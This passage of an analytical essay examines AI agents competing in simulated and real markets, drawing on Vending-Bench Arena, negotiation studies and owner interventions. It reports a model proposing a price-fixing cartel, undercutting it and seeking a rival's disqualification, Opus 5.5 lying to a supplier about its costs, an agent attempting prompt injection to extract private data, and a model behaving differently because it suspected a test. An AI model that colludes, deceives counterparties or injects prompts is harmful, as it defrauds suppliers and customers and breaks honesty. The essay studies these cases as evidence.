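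Telling an agent to "be aggressive" changes its tone, while giving it a patience value changes which offers are worth accepting. Both agents in the experiment also knew each other's patience values. A company that writes a high patience value into its own agent's prompt cannot assume the other side will know or believe it. The 90% figure would also be lower if the values tested had been closer together.

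### Competing shops in Vending-Bench Arena

Most of these studies put a buyer against a seller. Vending-Bench Arena is closer to the kettle market because it has competing sellers. In the solo version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, trying to end with as much money as possible. In the Arena, several models run machines at the same location.

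In September 2026, Andon Labs ran three new models six times each alone and then in four Arena games together.

| Model | Average final balance alone | Average final balance in the Arena | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |

GPT-6 Sol, the best solo performer, was also the best competitor, winning three of the four games. Its lead over Opus 5.5 fell from about $5,200 solo to $2,400 in the Arena. The order of the other two models means little, since only $164 separated them in the Arena, while the solo leaderboard gives margins of roughly $1,000 to $2,100 on averages of five runs.

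These results don't show whether GPT-6 Sol adapted better to the other two shops or simply ordered and priced better from the first day. Comparing two identical models, one without access to its notes or sales history, would better test how much adapting within a game helps.

### When rivals respond

The single-learner model assumes that rivals do not change their behavior. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes an earlier Arena game in which they did. The agents could email one another, and drinks cost each of them $1.50. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum selling price of $2.15 for drinks. When the others agreed, it charged $2.14, and Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight.

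If three shops had been sharing the customers equally and every customer bought the cheapest bottle, undercutting would have raised GPT-5.6 Sol's profit per customer in the market from about 22 cents to 64 cents. Against a rival that did not adapt, it would have kept that gain for the rest of the year. But Opus sent an angry email the next day and cut its own price to $2.14, so the undercutting no longer brought in extra customers. GPT-5.6 Sol then asked the game's management to fine or disqualify Opus.

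Rivals that respond therefore shrink the advantage, and the evidence for this is good. The water case is a single episode, but the simulated markets with two learners also support this, as do the price effects in Project Deal, which nearly cancel out. Opus responded within days of losing its sales, far sooner than a Q-learner would.

How much of the advantage remains is less certain. The cleanest way to test this would be to start an Arena game between identical models, upgrade one shop's model, and then upgrade the others one at a time.

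### When the agent trained elsewhere

The single-learner case also involves training on the live market, but the agents in these experiments had general skills from training elsewhere and adapted only through their context.

This can help the agent at first and hurt it later. The advantage can begin at once, because the agent does not have to go through hundreds of thousands of poor trials first. Opus agents got better prices in Project Deal without any practice in that market. Later, the agent may miss gains that a learner would find by adjusting to particular rivals for months. There is no reliable estimate of the size of either effect, so the evidence on this assumption is weak.

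Simulations are a poor substitute for the missing evidence if a model recognizes them. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in the solo vending benchmark, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It had read the benchmark's paper, suspected throughout the year that it was being tested, and treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap. It also placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices and negotiated weakly. Its score therefore doesn't show how it would trade with suppliers it believed were real.

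In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents invent businesses and try to make a profit in the real world. By early December 2026, eight of these businesses had each made between zero and four sales and lost between $18 and $503. New businesses often lose money at first, and there was no comparison group of human founders, so these results show only that a good score in a simulated shop does not guarantee customers in a real one.

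Replacing the model adds another complication, because the advantage then changes in steps. GPT-6 Sol ended its solo year with 50% more money than GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas Opus 5.5 ended with $1,947 less than Opus 5. A company that lets its developer update the model automatically could gain or lose that much overnight, even if its rivals didn't change. The fall from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 may be partly chance, but refusing to join cartels can't explain it, since a model running alone has nobody to collude with.

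### When agents can exchange messages

Dale's system influenced its rivals only through prices. Language-model agents can also make promises, threats and false claims, which tends to change who loses from the advantage.

A price cartel takes money from customers for as long as it holds, but an agent can also take money from a supplier by lying. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had requested but failed to get. The new supplier matched the false price, and Opus 5.5's profit on soda rose even though it had not improved its pricing or its choice of stock.

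Strong evidence shows that messages change the outcome. When Liang and Xu restricted agents to numerical offers, the buyer's share in negotiations between two copies of GPT-5-mini rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. The same restriction shifted the division toward sellers for Google's two stronger models, so messages don't consistently favor either side. Vaccaro's study of more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, which 凤凰网科技 also describes, includes one in which an agent tried to extract private information through prompt injection (text written to make another model follow hidden instructions). An agent that is good at prompt injection could beat a rival with much better judgment about prices.

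The timing of messages may also matter. Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace*, which simulated a market with agents on both sides, found manipulation and a bias toward speed as the market grew. With such a bias, a shop could win customers by answering first, even if its learning competitor had found a better offer.

### When owners step in

Nobody intervened in Project Deal, and the management in the July Arena games answered every complaint with the same noncommittal message. Real owners can stop a bad deal, change the instructions or replace the agent, and each of these should shrink a rival's advantage.

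Intervention works best against large, obvious losses. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and none for the strongest. A few lines of code that calculate the profit and reject any unprofitable contract before the agent signs would block all of these. An owner can also withhold information that weakens the agent's bargaining. Zhu and colleagues found that buyers with large budgets gave in early and got smaller discounts than buyers with small budgets did on the same products. A person willing to pay €1,000 might do better by giving the agent a limit of €800, at the risk of losing some deals.

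Small losses are much harder to notice. For the 44 items that sold once through Opus and once through Haiku in Project Deal's mixed markets, Opus got $3.64 more on average (p = 0.011). Those figures imply that the difference had a standard deviation of about $9 across items. An owner would need to sell around 25 items with each model for the average gap to reach twice its standard error. Most people in the experiment completed only a handful of deals, so their failure to notice the gap is weak evidence that they were inattentive.

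The evidence that owners would shrink the advantage is moderate for losses that a simple check can catch and weak for the rest. A platform that handles thousands of deals could easily detect a $3 disadvantage, but it would have to compare prices across its users and tell those who were losing. Anthropic is weighing how often agents should consult their users during a negotiation, according to a person in a *Financial Times* report cited by 凤凰网科技. More consultation would catch more mistakes like the second snowboard but would slow the agents down.

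### When the systems share a developer

Agents from one developer may bargain in similar ways even when some are much stronger than others. When copies of the same model bargained with each other, the buyer's share stayed between 38% and 42% from OpenAI's weakest model in the study to its strongest. Qwen models varied more, with the buyer's share ranging from 53% to 91%, but the buyer got more than half with every Qwen model.

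A habit like this changes who gets the money across a whole market. If every seller of kettles used a Qwen model, none would have an advantage over the others, and their suppliers' or customers' agents would get better terms from all of them. If every seller had used Opus 5, customers might have faced a cartel, and the update to Opus 5.5 might have ended it everywhere at about the same time. Anthropic found that similar agents can also turn against one another at the same time.

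The thousands of negotiations in Liang and Xu's study are good evidence that models from the same developer can share bargaining habits. The evidence about whole markets is much weaker because it comes mostly from small groups of agents. In practice, a shop's advantage depends partly on which AI agents its competitors buy, and it may not be able to observe that choice until their prices change.
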